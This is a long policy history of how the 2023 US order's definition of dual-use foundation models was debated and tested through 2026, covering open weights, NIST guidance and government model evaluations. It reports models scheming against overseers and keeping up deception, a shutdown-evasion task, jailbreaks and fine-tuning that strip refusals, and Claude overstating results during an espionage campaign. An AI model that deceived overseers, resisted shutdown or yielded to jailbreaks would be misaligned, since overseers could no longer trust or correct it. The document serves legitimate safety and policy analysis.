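The claim that chatbots add little to the risk of biological weapons is weaker than it was, but it has not been refuted. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper published a year after the red-team study, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". However, they relied on examples rather than a comparison of people with and without a model, and they called for better benchmarks. Developers also became more cautious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help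 a novice cause severe harm. These decisions show that the companies no longer trusted the reassuring results of 2024, but the sceptics can still object that nobody has shown that a novice with a chatbot can succeed in a laboratory.

The hacking danger is no longer speculative. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude looked for weaknesses and wrote attack code, doing 80 to 90% of the work by Anthropic's estimate, while people picked the targets and approved the key decisions. Claude also overstated its findings and made up login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Even so, this is close to the "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" in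 the 2023 definition, and far beyond what GPT-4 could do, since it was poor at exploiting flaws. Comparing a model to a search engine makes little sense when the model carries out most of the attack. The case also strengthens the complaint that the order was too weak, since the Commerce Department could have read about such a model but not delayed it.

Evidence about human control is more mixed. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, gave six models a goal and then let them find out that their overseers' plans conflicted with it. Five of the six schemed against their overseers in at least one test, for example by trying to switch off a monitoring program. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 about what it had done, it usually kept up the deception. Apollo could run the same situation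 many times and count the results, so it is hard to maintain that nobody can test for such behaviour. But many of the tests included instructions to pursue the goal above all else, so they are better evidence of what the models could do than of what they would do unprompted. The 2023 definition concerned only ability, but it did not specify how often a model would have to succeed in evading "human control or oversight". Some later models have remarked during tests that they were probably being tested, so a good score may partly reflect how a model behaves when it thinks it is being watched.

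## The dispute over open models, 2023 and 2024

Alstott had warned senators that nobody could stop a published model from spreading. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their best models but kept the weights on servers they controlled. Meta, Mistral AI, Stability AI and others posted model weights online, so anyone could download a model, run it on their own machine and change it. People often call such models open source, although developers don't always release the training data or code.

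### Why the definition worried open developers

Under Section 3(k), a model could qualify as a dual-use foundation model because of what someone could easily modify it to do, even if it had safeguards. A model with published weights might therefore qualify because of changes that people outside the developer could make.

Removing a model's refusals was easy. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did it to Meta's model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test prompts. But even without its refusals, Llama 2 would have met the definition only if it was capable enough to help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack.

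The order did not restrict the publication of weights, and even Llama 3.1 405B, released later, fell below its reporting threshold. Developers of open models mostly feared how officials might later use the order's new category of "dual-use foundation models."

### The objections

On 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order, academics, investors and startup executives published an open letter to him. The signers included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify also signed, according to the Press Herald. According to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024), the signers feared that the order would stifle open-source AI and that the vague term "dual-use foundation model" would impose heavy reporting duties on small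 companies. Startups rarely have staff who work only on compliance. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, worried that "overhyped dangers" would lead to licensing rules that "crush open source".

Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that large companies had shaped the rules to hold back competitors. The reporting rules are poor evidence for this, since the Commerce Department thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and the largest developers were most likely to be among them. The worry is more plausible as a forecast, because smaller companies would eventually have to report if computing became cheaper and the thresholds stayed the same. A licensing requirement would burden them far more than emailing a quarterly report.

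That December, Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, made a fuller case to senators in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023). He argued that open code is safer because thousands of people can look for flaws in it, that academics can't afford to train large models themselves, and that restrictions would help China. The comparison with code is only partly right. A programmer can read a line of code and fix it for the next release, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly obscure, and even if a model is fixed, an attacker can keep using the old version. Casado also told the senators that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. He later admitted that this claim, which also appeared in the letter to Biden, was false.

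In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in his newsletter Hardcore Software, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky compared the definition to the US government's old restrictions on encryption. Officials had treated strong encryption software as a munition, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts to show how absurd this was. Sinofsky expected a similar fight over free speech if officials tried to restrict open models. It is unclear who would win, because some American courts have treated source code as protected speech but might not extend that protection to model weights, which people don't read as they do code.

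Sinofsky also claimed that every existing model met the definition, because even poor ones could do the things it named, and so could the internet. But if the internet already provides the same help, a chatbot does not "substantially" lower the barrier to making a weapon, so it falls outside that part of the definition.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's position in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), published with Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that large institutions running powerful models could check the power of small malicious groups. He also doubted that keeping models closed would stop hostile governments from getting them, since spies could steal them. His argument about large institutions is more convincing for hacking, where a bank can use AI to defend itself, than for biology,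 where a better model in a government laboratory may not stop an outbreak in time.

Civil society groups and academics defended openness, as did companies and investors with money at stake. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla, other civil society groups and academics in a letter urging Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to protect openness. CDT cited the letter in its own comments to the government (CDT, 2024).

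### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that sells access to a model can block a user, filter requests or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to copies on other people's machines. If it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can warn people but can't recall the copies. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

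Closed models have weaknesses too. Researchers removed GPT-4's protections through the service that lets customers retrain it. But OpenAI could inspect the data customers uploaded, add safety examples to the training or close an account.

Days before Biden signed the order, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) published a test of the danger in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* They asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using both the ordinary Llama 2 and a version without safeguards. The ordinary model usually refused, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody did the exercise with only a search engine, so the study could not show how much the model helped beyond what a web search would have provided.

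### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought many studies of open models had this flaw. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they proposed six steps for estimating how much risk an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already pose. The steps can be applied to the order's second named danger, automated hacking, as it stood in 2024:

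1. **Identify the threat.** "Cyber risk" is too vague. A usable description might be a criminal gang that downloads a model, retrains it on attack code and uses it to find flaws in hospital software.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** The gang already has fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it crashes, and Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools. It may also be able to trick a closed model into helping.
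3. **Assess the existing defences.** Software companies run fuzzers themselves, pay outsiders who report flaws, and send out patches.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Testers would compare hackers who have the open model with equally skilled hackers who have everything in step 2. In 2024 there was little sign of a large difference, and GPT-4 itself was poor at exploiting flaws.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** A software company can run the same model on its own code and fix what it finds. A hospital may take months to install the patch.
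6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** This example assumes that defenders have at least as much skill and computing power as the gang, and that the next open model won't be much better.

In their own analysis of automated vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low at the time. But they found that open image generators had already made it much easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, a harm that Section 3(k) does not mention.

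The framework stops people from blaming a model for information that is in any library. Its weakness is that each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. If each new open model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous step by one percentage point over the previous model, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the chance has risen by ten points.

### The government's study

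In section 4.6 of the order, the White House acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" from published model weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In a notice of 26 February 2024, NTIA (2024) asked for comments on the risks, the benefits and possible rules. It received 332 comments and held two public events.

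One question was which models the study covered. The Center for Health Security, a biosecurity centre, argued in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the definition could include broad biological design tools as well as chatbots. NTIA was sympathetic. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, found that Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, seemed to meet most of the requirements, and recommended considering capable biological tools of any size. The agency also read "tens of billions" of parameters as a minimum of 10 billion. It conceded that size was a poor guide to ability, since Meta's Llama 3 8B, too small to count, beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

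NTIA adopted a strict version of marginal risk. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines and smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition makes sense when deciding whether to restrict a new release, because a ban can't remove models already in circulation. Its baseline also moves, as described above. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

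The agency stated that no current model offered help with CBRN weapons beyond what was on the internet. This claim is stronger than its evidence, and in the same chapter the agency called the comparison with search engines and closed models "unclear". It thought phishing might be the largest added hacking risk in the near term. It discussed evasion of human control only in an endnote, where it called the danger "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex tasks independently.

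NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out a need for restrictions later. A ban would have slowed safety research and cut off the evidence the government needed, while foreign developers could have kept publishing. The agency acknowledged the main problem with waiting, which is that a model might be shown to be too dangerous to release only after its release.

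### What officials were to monitor

To address this problem, NTIA proposed watching the best closed models. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, open models would probably gain it later, and officials could use the time in between to prepare. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway". Officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set thresholds and decide in advance what to do when a model crossed one. The agency also wanted certain models to undergo testing before developers released their weights, and the results to be made public where possible.

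Its appendix includes a sample grid for a model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials could restrict certain classes of open and closed models, restrict materials, or tighten control over the retraining of closed models on sensitive data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or retraining |
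| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Models | Models | No action | No action |

NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. The grid makes the order's word "non-experts" more precise by specifying how much training a person would need, but it leaves out how often that person would succeed. A model that helped one hobbyist in a thousand would fall in the same column as one that helped half of them. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

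### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That leaves little time to test a closed model, agree on a restriction and put it into force before open models catch up.

Developers also began testing the kinds of modifications that had worried the order's drafters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it before the company released its weights in August 2025. They trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open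 models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

This was much closer to section 3(k) than a test of whether a model refuses would be. It was arguably stricter, since few outsiders have OpenAI's training methods and a modification that requires them is not easy. But OpenAI also relied partly on the comparison with open models already available, so the moving baseline affected an actual release decision.

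Another approach is to keep models from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method would do little to stop an attacker who could search for the right papers.

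Hacking is now a stronger reason for caution about open models than it was in 2024. During the 2025 espionage campaign that relied on Claude, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and warned victims. Nobody could have done this if the attackers had run an open model on their own servers.

American policy nevertheless moved towards openness. In *The State of American AI Policy* (August 2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for putting open source at its centre, and gave China's rapid progress as one reason for the change. Their firm, a16z, has estimated that 80% of open-source AI developers use Chinese tools. The firm invests in AI companies, so its estimate is not neutral, but widespread use of Chinese models would limit what an American ban on publishing weights could achieve.

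The dispute intensified again in July 2026. TechRadar reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had been accused of building its open model Kimi K3 by training on answers from Claude Fable 5, a closed model. If the accusation is true, a company can keep its model's weights secret and still have some of the model's abilities appear in an open one. That month, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, warned Washington against restricting open models too much, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI also signed the warning, although critics in 2023 had accused it and Microsoft of favouring regulation to protect their lead. Anthropic and Google did not sign. The signatories conceded that it is hard to track how people use open models, which can complicate efforts to stop cybercrime, but argued that outside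 researchers would find and fix more flaws (SiliconANGLE).

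## 2024: agencies turn the named risks into tests

While companies argued about open models, federal agencies had to work out how to test for the dangers named in the 2023 order. Phrases such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" left open which questions to ask a model, who should ask them, and what score should cause concern. Most of this work went to NIST's US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

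### Two studies of weapons risks

In section 4.4 of the order, Biden had asked for two studies of how AI might contribute to weapons. The Department of Homeland Security completed one, *Reducing the Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Threats*, in April 2024. The department found that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill, a wider group than the "non-experts" in the order's definition. It also warned that gaps in biological and chemical security rules could make dangerous research more likely as AI tools spread, though it expected AI to help people detect and respond to attacks. The report was based on consultations with experts, so it supports the case for testing but doesn't show how much any particular model would help an attacker.

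The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, wrote the other study under a contract with the Defense Department. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* came out in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order, and focused on specialised biological tools. The committee found that these tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary training data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still have to make it in a laboratory. The committee recommended watching for new data and abilities that would change these conclusions.

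Part of the finding about viruses was out of date within six months. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers started from a well-studied natural virus, so the work was still some way from inventing a human pathogen. The committee's point about laboratory work still holds, because the team had to build and test hundreds of designs to find those 16.

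### NIST's guidance on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its testing guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. It released a second draft (US AI Safety Institute, 2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, according to a notice copied by FR Tracker, a website that follows federal regulations.

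The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the companies that first build a model. In the second draft, the US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), developers have seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before training it.
2. Plan how to manage those risks.
3. Protect the model from theft, if stealing it would be dangerous.
4. Measure the risk.
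5. Put safeguards in place before release.
6. Watch for misuse afterwards and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

For the first objective, a developer writes a "threat profile". If the developer is concerned that its next model could help someone with no scientific training release a known virus, it would describe the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The developer would then estimate how likely and how severe that harm is, along with the model's marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed for open models.

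In the chemical and biological appendix, the institute divided an attacker's obstacles into three kinds. Technical obstacles include not knowing how to fix a failed experiment, which a model may be able to help with. Operational obstacles include having no laboratory. A model can't supply one, but it might suggest a way to manage with less equipment. The third kind is lack of motivation, and a model that makes a project look manageable could encourage someone to try it.

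The appendix describes three sample attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Only the last closely resembles the "non-experts" in the order. The order's example leaves out the trained scientist.

### How to measure the threat

The institute suggested starting with cheap automated tests. If a model fails questions that are much easier than the real task, it probably can't do the real task either. If it does well, the developer should move on to slower and more precise tests. The chemical and biological appendix describes four types:

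- **Automated benchmarks** are large sets of questions with known answers.
- **Assistant tasks** require the model to give usable instructions for a piece of work, which testers then grade.
- **Expert assessments** have specialists question the model and judge its answers.
- **Uplift studies** compare people who have the model with people who don't, on paper or in a laboratory.

The institute thought laboratory studies usually gave the most reliable evidence, but they are expensive, and testing a chatbot does not justify making a dangerous virus. It proposed using a "safe proxy", such as having participants make a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. A company without a laboratory could compare its model with one that someone else had tested this way. If the company's model does much worse than the tested model on questions about fixing failed experiments, it probably gives less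 help in the laboratory too.

Much of the advice on uplift studies relates to weaknesses in the RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024. The institute wanted enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and RAND's 12 main teams were too few for that. It also wanted researchers to look at unusually successful participants, since a model that does little for most people could still make a few dangerous. It advised giving participants in laboratory studies several attempts, because people often improve a lot after their first failure.

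The cyber appendix describes three ways a model could make attacks worse. It could automate slow work so that the same criminals can attack more targets, help attackers use techniques that are now too difficult or expensive, or coach beginners through an attack. The institute distinguished between finding a common flaw in a website and breaking into a well-defended operating system, both of which could count as "vulnerability discovery" under the order. It also wanted testers to consider whether an attacker could keep trying. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is useful against a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but much less useful against a live network, where someone would notice the 19 failures.

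None of this settles how much help is "substantial". The institute left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, as NIST had done in its 2023 framework, but advised companies to consider delaying a model if no available safeguard was good enough.

### What the guidance covered

The institute quoted the order's whole definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the third danger, evasion of human control, but limited the guidance to deliberate misuse and excluded accidents. The guidance therefore mostly omits the third danger, because a model that deceives its operators without anyone asking it to is not being misused. The guidance lists radiological and nuclear weapons among its examples of misuse but has no appendix on testing for either.

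The institute also added sexual images of children and fake sexual images of real people, two harms that are not in section 3(k). It could do this because the order's list of dangers was open-ended. NIST covered bias in separate guidance, a profile on generative AI called AI 600-1.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said it had urged NIST to admit the limits of measuring misuse and to label some practices "aspirational". In the second draft, NIST acknowledged that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully with existing science, though it did not go quite as far as the association had asked. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

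### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after release, and would work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest ways to make the models safer.

The agreements let the institute's staff test models themselves, which section 4.2 of the order had not provided for. However, the agreements were voluntary, covered only two companies, and gave the institute no power to delay a release.

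The UK AI Safety Institute had already tested publicly available models in April 2024 on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) published their first joint test in November 2024. It covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the new model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in some tests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

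In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated computer and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit. Staff first tried the setup on a separate set of tasks and fixed problems that might have lowered the model's performance.

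For biology, the American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection about practical research. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. The model could use a programming tool for the sequence and cloning questions. It did slightly better than human experts on sequences and about as well on tables, but clearly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

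These questions were about ordinary biology. The American institute acknowledged that it had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons, and wrote that laboratory studies with people would better indicate real effects. The tests therefore measured some skills needed to make a biological weapon, but did not directly measure how much the model would help a beginner make one.

The hacking tests were closer to the order's wording. Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The American institute took 40 from Cybench, a public collection based on professional competitions. The British institute used 47, including 32 it developed privately so the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data.

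British experts rated each challenge by the skill it needed. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Given ten attempts at each challenge, Claude solved 90% at the technical non-expert level and 36% at the apprentice level. The June version of Claude solved 82% and 29%. There were only 14 apprentice challenges, so the difference at that level is one challenge.

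Staff also gave Claude hints on a few challenges it had failed. One required exploiting three software flaws. Claude consistently found two but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with more help.

The institutes tested Claude's ability to develop AI partly because a model that can't carry out an attack might still help someone build another model that can. In nine tasks from MLAgentBench, Claude had to make an AI system more accurate or faster. It averaged 57%, where 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting point and 100% meant matching the best human result.

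The British institute bypassed the safeguards easily. It reused, unchanged, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) that it had developed against the June version. The new model complied with 78% of a set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The requests concerned illegal activities, hacking, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Graders judged only whether Claude complied, not whether its answers were accurate, so these figures do not show that it gave anyone a working recipe for a weapon. When Claude worked as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

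### The test of o1

The joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. OpenAI released the model on 5 December, according to the US AI Safety Institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to the tool and formatting problems, but thought a version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

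The table gives the main scores from both tests. In the hacking figures, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The other figures are averages.

| Test | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Cybench (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
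| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI systems, MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two cells have two figures because the summaries and the detailed results differ. The discrepancy for o1 matters more, because o1 equalled the new Claude at the apprentice level under one figure and fell behind it under the other.

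o1's clearest advance was on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. The best comparison model solved 14, but a difference of four challenges is a small basis for predicting how o1 would do on new ones. In both tests, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the National Security Agency and from the agency that protects civilian government networks also read o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

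In biology, o1 did about as well as human experts on questions about tables and worse on the other four question sets. When the American institute ran the cloning questions 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts on those too. The institute also rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had made the models look somewhat more capable than they were. The British institute again withheld its biology findings.

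In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results.

### What the institutes could not conclude

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They had tested early versions for a limited time, using fairly simple software around the models, and had spent much less than they would have paid a person for the same work. A patient attacker with more money might get more out of either model. The British institute had no challenges at the level of government hackers and did not test the models on social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

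Neither report includes a published test of whether a model could help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, all of which the order names as dangers. Chemical weapons come up only in the Claude safeguards test, which measured refusals.

Neither institute had a separate test for evasion of human control. The closest was a British task called "Avoid Shutdown" in the o1 report, which the institute classed as software engineering. The model had to keep a program writing a certain value to a file after the model itself was shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the new Claude in 21%. This is some evidence that the models could set up a process that is hard to stop. But the testers had told them to do it, and the models did not need to deceive a supervisor, though deception is central to the order's wording.

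### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

On 24 October 2024, Biden assigned the testing to particular agencies in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for AI companies and directed it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release. These would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Where appropriate, they would also cover discrimination and privacy, which neither joint test examined.

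Biden gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of "biological and/or chemical weapons", carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the creation of other models able to do these things. The "and/or" allowed the institute to test for biological weapons risks without testing for chemical ones.

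The National Security Agency's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far models could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. It would need secure facilities, automated tests, a way for specialists to question models directly, and legal arrangements for bringing in companies' private models. It had 180 days to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish that evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model. Where appropriate, testers would retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, which fits the order's phrase "could be easily modified".

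Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to agree on a roadmap, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project.

On autonomy, the memorandum covers what a model can do without human help, including malicious acts. It does not mention deception or evasion of oversight, the order's third danger. A model that hides its mistakes from its supervisor might do poorly on a test of autonomy and still fit that description. The institute could have added tests for deception and evasion under "other risks", but Biden did not require them or assign anyone to run classified ones.

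The table shows how far each danger in the order had got by January 2025.

| Danger in the order | NIST misuse guidance | Published joint tests | Assigned tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Detailed methods | Laboratory questions and refusals | AI Safety Institute, with classified tests planned |
| Chemical weapons | Detailed methods, shared with biology | Refusals only | AI Safety Institute, with classified tests planned |
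| Radiological weapons | Named, without methods | None | Energy Department |
| Nuclear weapons | Named, without methods | None | Energy Department |
| Cyberattacks | Detailed methods | Hacking challenges | AI Safety Institute and National Security Agency |
| Evasion of human control | Quoted from the order, without methods | One related task | AI Safety Institute, for autonomy only |

### Why nuclear testing went to the government

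The main reason is probably legal. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. The government has argued that this includes information people work out from public sources. In 1979 it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had no access to secrets. It dropped the case after others published similar information.

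A company that wanted to test its own model thoroughly could not legally hold the correct answers without clearance, and if the model produced a good answer, the company might have restricted data on its servers. Biden anticipated this problem and told the Energy Department to recommend any steps needed to keep such data from getting out.

Some of this testing had already begun. Axios reported in November 2024 that NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April in a top-secret setting. Working with the agency and using its knowledge of what was dangerous, Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The company reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests.

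Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. Scientists publish most research on dangerous pathogens, and many of the people who understand it work at universities and companies, so an AI developer can hire virologists to write and grade a test. OpenAI did this long before the memorandum. The government knows more than developers about who might attempt an attack and how. The US AI Safety Institute proposed in its misuse guidance that companies assess what their models can do while officials supply information about likely attackers.

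A secret government programme to test how well AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons might also cause diplomatic problems, because the United States has signed treaties banning these weapons and the tests might look like weapons research. Biden wanted the roadmap to include safeguards so that nobody would "misconstrue" the tests. Testing AI for nuclear risks is less likely to be misread this way because the country openly has nuclear weapons.

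The public can't examine classified results on nuclear risks, so it has to trust the government to act if they are bad. Companies can publish their biology results, but they choose the tests, the participants and how much to disclose. The government's own published biology tests were too limited to check the companies' results.

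## How developers cited the White House texts in their system cards

Most of what the public knows about dangerous capability tests comes from the developers. In the July 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to test new models in five risk areas and to publish reports on what they found. Between December 2023 and December 2024, five of them issued detailed reports on major models. Four of the five mentioned the White House, each in a different role.

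### The authority each company cited

Amazon cited the White House commitments most directly. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a report on models it announced in December 2024, Amazon wrote that it worked with outside red-teamers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House". This fits the July 2023 commitments, in which the companies agreed to use independent experts for part of their testing. Amazon described the outside work as adding to its in-house efforts, which covered all aspects of hacking.

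In its report on Gemini 1.0, *Gemini* (December 2023, later revised), Google said it chose outside groups for their expertise in areas that included those "outlined within the White House Commitments", the 2023 order and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. For its own tests of dangerous capabilities, Google instead cited a paper that Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had published in May 2023, two months before the commitments.

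OpenAI gave its White House commitments as a reason for publishing the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), whose introduction describes the publication as "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House". For the tests, the company cited its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which is a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

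The abstract of Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) also credits the company's own safety framework, referring to catastrophic-risk assessments that Anthropic had "committed to in our Responsible Scaling Policy", which dates from September 2023. Much later in the card, Anthropic wrote that this policy "overlaps substantially" with the White House voluntary commitments and with "recent red-teaming guidance" in the 2023 order. The second comparison is puzzling because the order contained hardly any guidance on how to red-team a model. It told NIST to write some, and the first draft on misuse came out four months after the Claude 3 card. Anthropic may have meant the interim reporting list.

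The safety chapter of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) doesn't mention the White House. Meta based its safety benchmarks largely on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests. In a separate account of its work on Llama 3.1, Meta said the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum help it develop best practices. The Frontier Model Forum is indirectly linked to the White House commitments of July 2023, in which companies promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

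The table shows which of the five July areas each company reported testing. A company may have run other tests without publishing them.

| Model and date of report | Authority cited | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Hacking | Tool use | Self-replication | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
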